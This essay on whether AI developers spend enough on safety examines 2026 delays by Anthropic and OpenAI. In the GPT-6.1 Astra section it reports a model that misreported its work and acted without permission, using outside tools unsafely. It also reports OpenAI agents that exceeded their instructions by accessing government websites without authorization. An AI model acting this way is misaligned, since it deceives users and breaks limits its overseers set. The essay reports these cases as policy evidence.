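In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. That estimate covers the whole field, and companies keep much of their research private, so it is a poor guide to how much any one developer spends on safety.

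Gan assumes that a developer uses 5% of its computing power for safety and 50% for capability research. Safety would then get about 9% of the computing power used for research. To raise that to a third without using more computing power for research overall, the developer would have to increase safety from 5% of its total to about 18% and cut capability research from 50% to about 37%.

The one-third figure is a judgment about priorities by Bengio and colleagues. They did not derive it from an estimate of how much harm another dollar would prevent, which the weak version of the claim depends on. Gan's model comes closer to providing that estimate. In its main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the developer goes at full speed. It falls to 51% if a regulator moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, and customers lose about two months' worth of services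 over 18 months. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. A 5% safety share would be far too low on those numbers, but they depend on the scenario's guesses about how well safety research works.

The extra computing power could also come from capability research, which would slow the developer down. Gan finds that customers lose less this way if research uses more than about 64% of computing power, because cutting a large research program delays it relatively little. Gan places the developer with the 73% figure above that level. If so, taking computing power from capability research to expand safety research would hurt its customers least, but the developer would lose ground to competitors.

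### Why every figure is uncertain

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research. Of that, $300 million goes to work whose only purpose is to reduce harm, such as testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon. Another $700 million goes to protecting its models from theft, and $1.5 billion to training them to behave as intended, which also makes them easier to sell. The company could truthfully announce that 25% of its research spending goes to safety. A critic who counted only the first item would get 3%, and someone who also counted theft protection would get 10%.

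Meta's board once boasted of $5 billion in safety spending, but most of that went to keeping its social networks safe, not to preventing AI from escaping control. Even an honest company has to decide how to count a researcher who works both on making a model more truthful and on making it better at following instructions. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder, and that legitimate safety research can also advance capability. A law requiring a one-third share for safety could therefore lead companies to relabel other teams as safety teams, unless auditors could examine the work itself.

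Budgets can also understate what a developer gives up. If a company finishes a model and doesn't sell it for four months, the lost revenue never appears as a safety expense.

### The models that Anthropic and OpenAI held back

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly held back training or releases:

| Starting in | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos-class models | About four months |
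| July | OpenAI | Some training, on more than one occasion | Temporarily |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently, though a successor came out in November |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its safeguards against misuse improve |
| November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research on stronger ones | 14 days |

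The Mythos delay is the hardest for defenders of the strong version to explain. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic first had the Mythos models in February but initially let only a small group of partners working on cyber defense use them. It made them generally available in June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In October, Dario Amodei included the delay in a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially, and wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

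Rivals probably gained. By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, a competitor took about eight months to come close in that skill, and Anthropic kept Mythos off the general market for about half of that time. Amodei's list also included the company's safeguards against biological weapons. He said they are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors mention them when trying to win customers.

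Part of the delay has a commercial explanation. Anthropic states in its S-1 that demand for computing power has historically exceeded its supply, and a company that cannot serve everybody loses less by withholding a model. Giving cyber-defense firms early access may also have won it loyal customers. But most of the people at greatest risk from a model that is good at breaking into computers are not Anthropic's customers, and four months is a long time in this industry. The account of how much the delay cost comes from Amodei, who was answering a critic, which weakens the evidence.

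### GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's pauses

On 28 September, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns, a rare step for a major developer. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It sometimes gave users a false account of what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

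With this decision, OpenAI gave up a finished product, but it could reuse what it had learned. It turned to later models that it expected to be more capable, and one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Rivals had only a few weeks to take advantage.

A company that cared only about profit might well have made the same choice as OpenAI. Businesses don't want software that misreports its work or does things they haven't approved, and customers notice these faults quickly. The decision is therefore weak evidence of concern for outsiders. It is still some evidence, because OpenAI could have tried what Google did in 2023, when it launched Bard over its own reviewers' objections and relied on disclaimers.

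OpenAI's pauses in training are less impressive. In July, Axios reported that Sam Altman had said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause training its models. In August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing development and releases because of security and alignment concerns (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*), but by the end of the month it had begun training a much more powerful model. It paused its most advanced training again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

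Any company might halt work after an accident to find out what went wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the changes of pace up to early September were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He also thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent the next incident.

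### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei said that the delay did not follow an accident, and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Anthropic used the time to strengthen security and monitoring, and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though it isn't clear from that total how many were serious. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that the company is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own code to make its models harder to steal.

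Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter. If it kept growing at that rate, and all the growth depended on releasing new models on time, a six-week delay would cost it about $4 billion in one quarter. This is a very rough upper limit, and the real loss is probably far smaller because its existing models keep selling and its research continued.

For the same reason, the delay does little to slow AI down. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. This estimate measures only the time gained and leaves out the benefit of better security. A delay can still be worthwhile because of the work staff do during it.

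In December it was too early to tell whether rivals had gained. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, Deutscher reports. If both companies delay by about the same amount, neither loses much ground to the other. In the same statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman defended commercial competition, which they said "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power.

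Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The stock had been trading for less than two weeks and had fallen below its initial price of $83 the week before, so the jump may have had other causes. If investors were rewarding the delay, that would count against the critics' view that shareholders punish caution, but it would also make the delay a poor example of a company making a financial sacrifice for safety.

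Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, 11 days before it published the essay announcing the delay. In September, Karpf (2026) had complained in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers, but not concerned enough to delay the offering. Karpf's conclusion that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned is too sweeping, because safety work and profit sometimes go together. But delaying the offering is a fair example of a cost that Anthropic chose not to bear.

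### The 14-day wait

The 14-day wait affects something close to the center of Anthropic's business. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. During the wait, though, Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

The wait applies again to each new model, so the total delay can be longer than 14 days. Lifland estimates that a developer who kept up the wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so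 their result is not independent confirmation.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plans to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour. He now thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. Even if six more generations of models each waited 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

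Amodei's essay proposes that the law should start by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's 14-day wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of what he thinks every company should have to do. A Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), interpreted the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and the AI race. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says Anthropic may extend it.

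Something other than profit could also explain the difference. A developer that cared only about safety might wait less on its own than it would want everyone to wait, because a less careful rival could overtake it in the meantime. That would still be the effect of competition on safety that the critics describe. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei, in his first essay on pacing, hoped for "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived. They estimate that even a 60-day wait would provide only about four months.

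### How voluntary the delays were

By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both under legal pressure. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had begun investigating them that summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had sent both companies subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). By then the European Commission had reportedly asked both how they test and contain their models, The Next Web wrote in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). In early December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies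 as soon as that month.

None of these actions had required a delay, so all the delays in the table count as voluntary under the definition used here. The legal pressure might explain some delays more than others. It explains little of the Mythos delay, which ended in June, before the Hugging Face break-in and the investigations that followed.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a more doubtful example of a delay by choice. A model that misleads users about what it has done might well interest a consumer protection agency, and OpenAI may have known about the investigation by September. The company also confirmed its decision the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House. California's lawsuit came seven weeks later, but OpenAI's lawyers must have expected something like it after the break-in.

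Anthropic's November delay came after the subpoenas, and better security would help the company answer investigators' questions. But postponing the training of a future model does little to limit liability for past incidents, so any outside influence seems more likely to have been political. Not all of the political pressure favored delay, though. Mills reports that Trump had written, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and had said he would not slow AI down.

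Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes has its hand forced in ways that are not obvious, and the same could be true of OpenAI.

### The strong claim and the weak one

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is enough to refute the strong claim that developers will spend little or nothing on safety unless someone forces them. If Amodei's account is even roughly right, the company gave up part of a valuable lead before the investigations began, mainly to protect strangers. The November delay is some further evidence against the claim, and GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence. These cases involve only two developers, so the claim could still be true of Google, Meta or xAI.

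The weak claim still holds, and some of the evidence for it comes from comparing what developers did with their own standards. OpenAI reportedly fell far short of the computing power it had promised for safety, and Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait than its chief executive recommends. Neither comparison depends on an outside estimate of how dangerous AI is. They don't prove that spending is too low, since a developer can set its target too high. But when a company does less than it thinks it should, that is hard to reconcile with the view that voluntary spending is about right.

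January will be a better test of Anthropic's willingness to delay for safety than the delay so far. Anthropic has said it will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready by then, and it will know more about what its rivals have built. If a rival has moved ahead and Anthropic still waits, it will be much easier to see what Anthropic is giving up.
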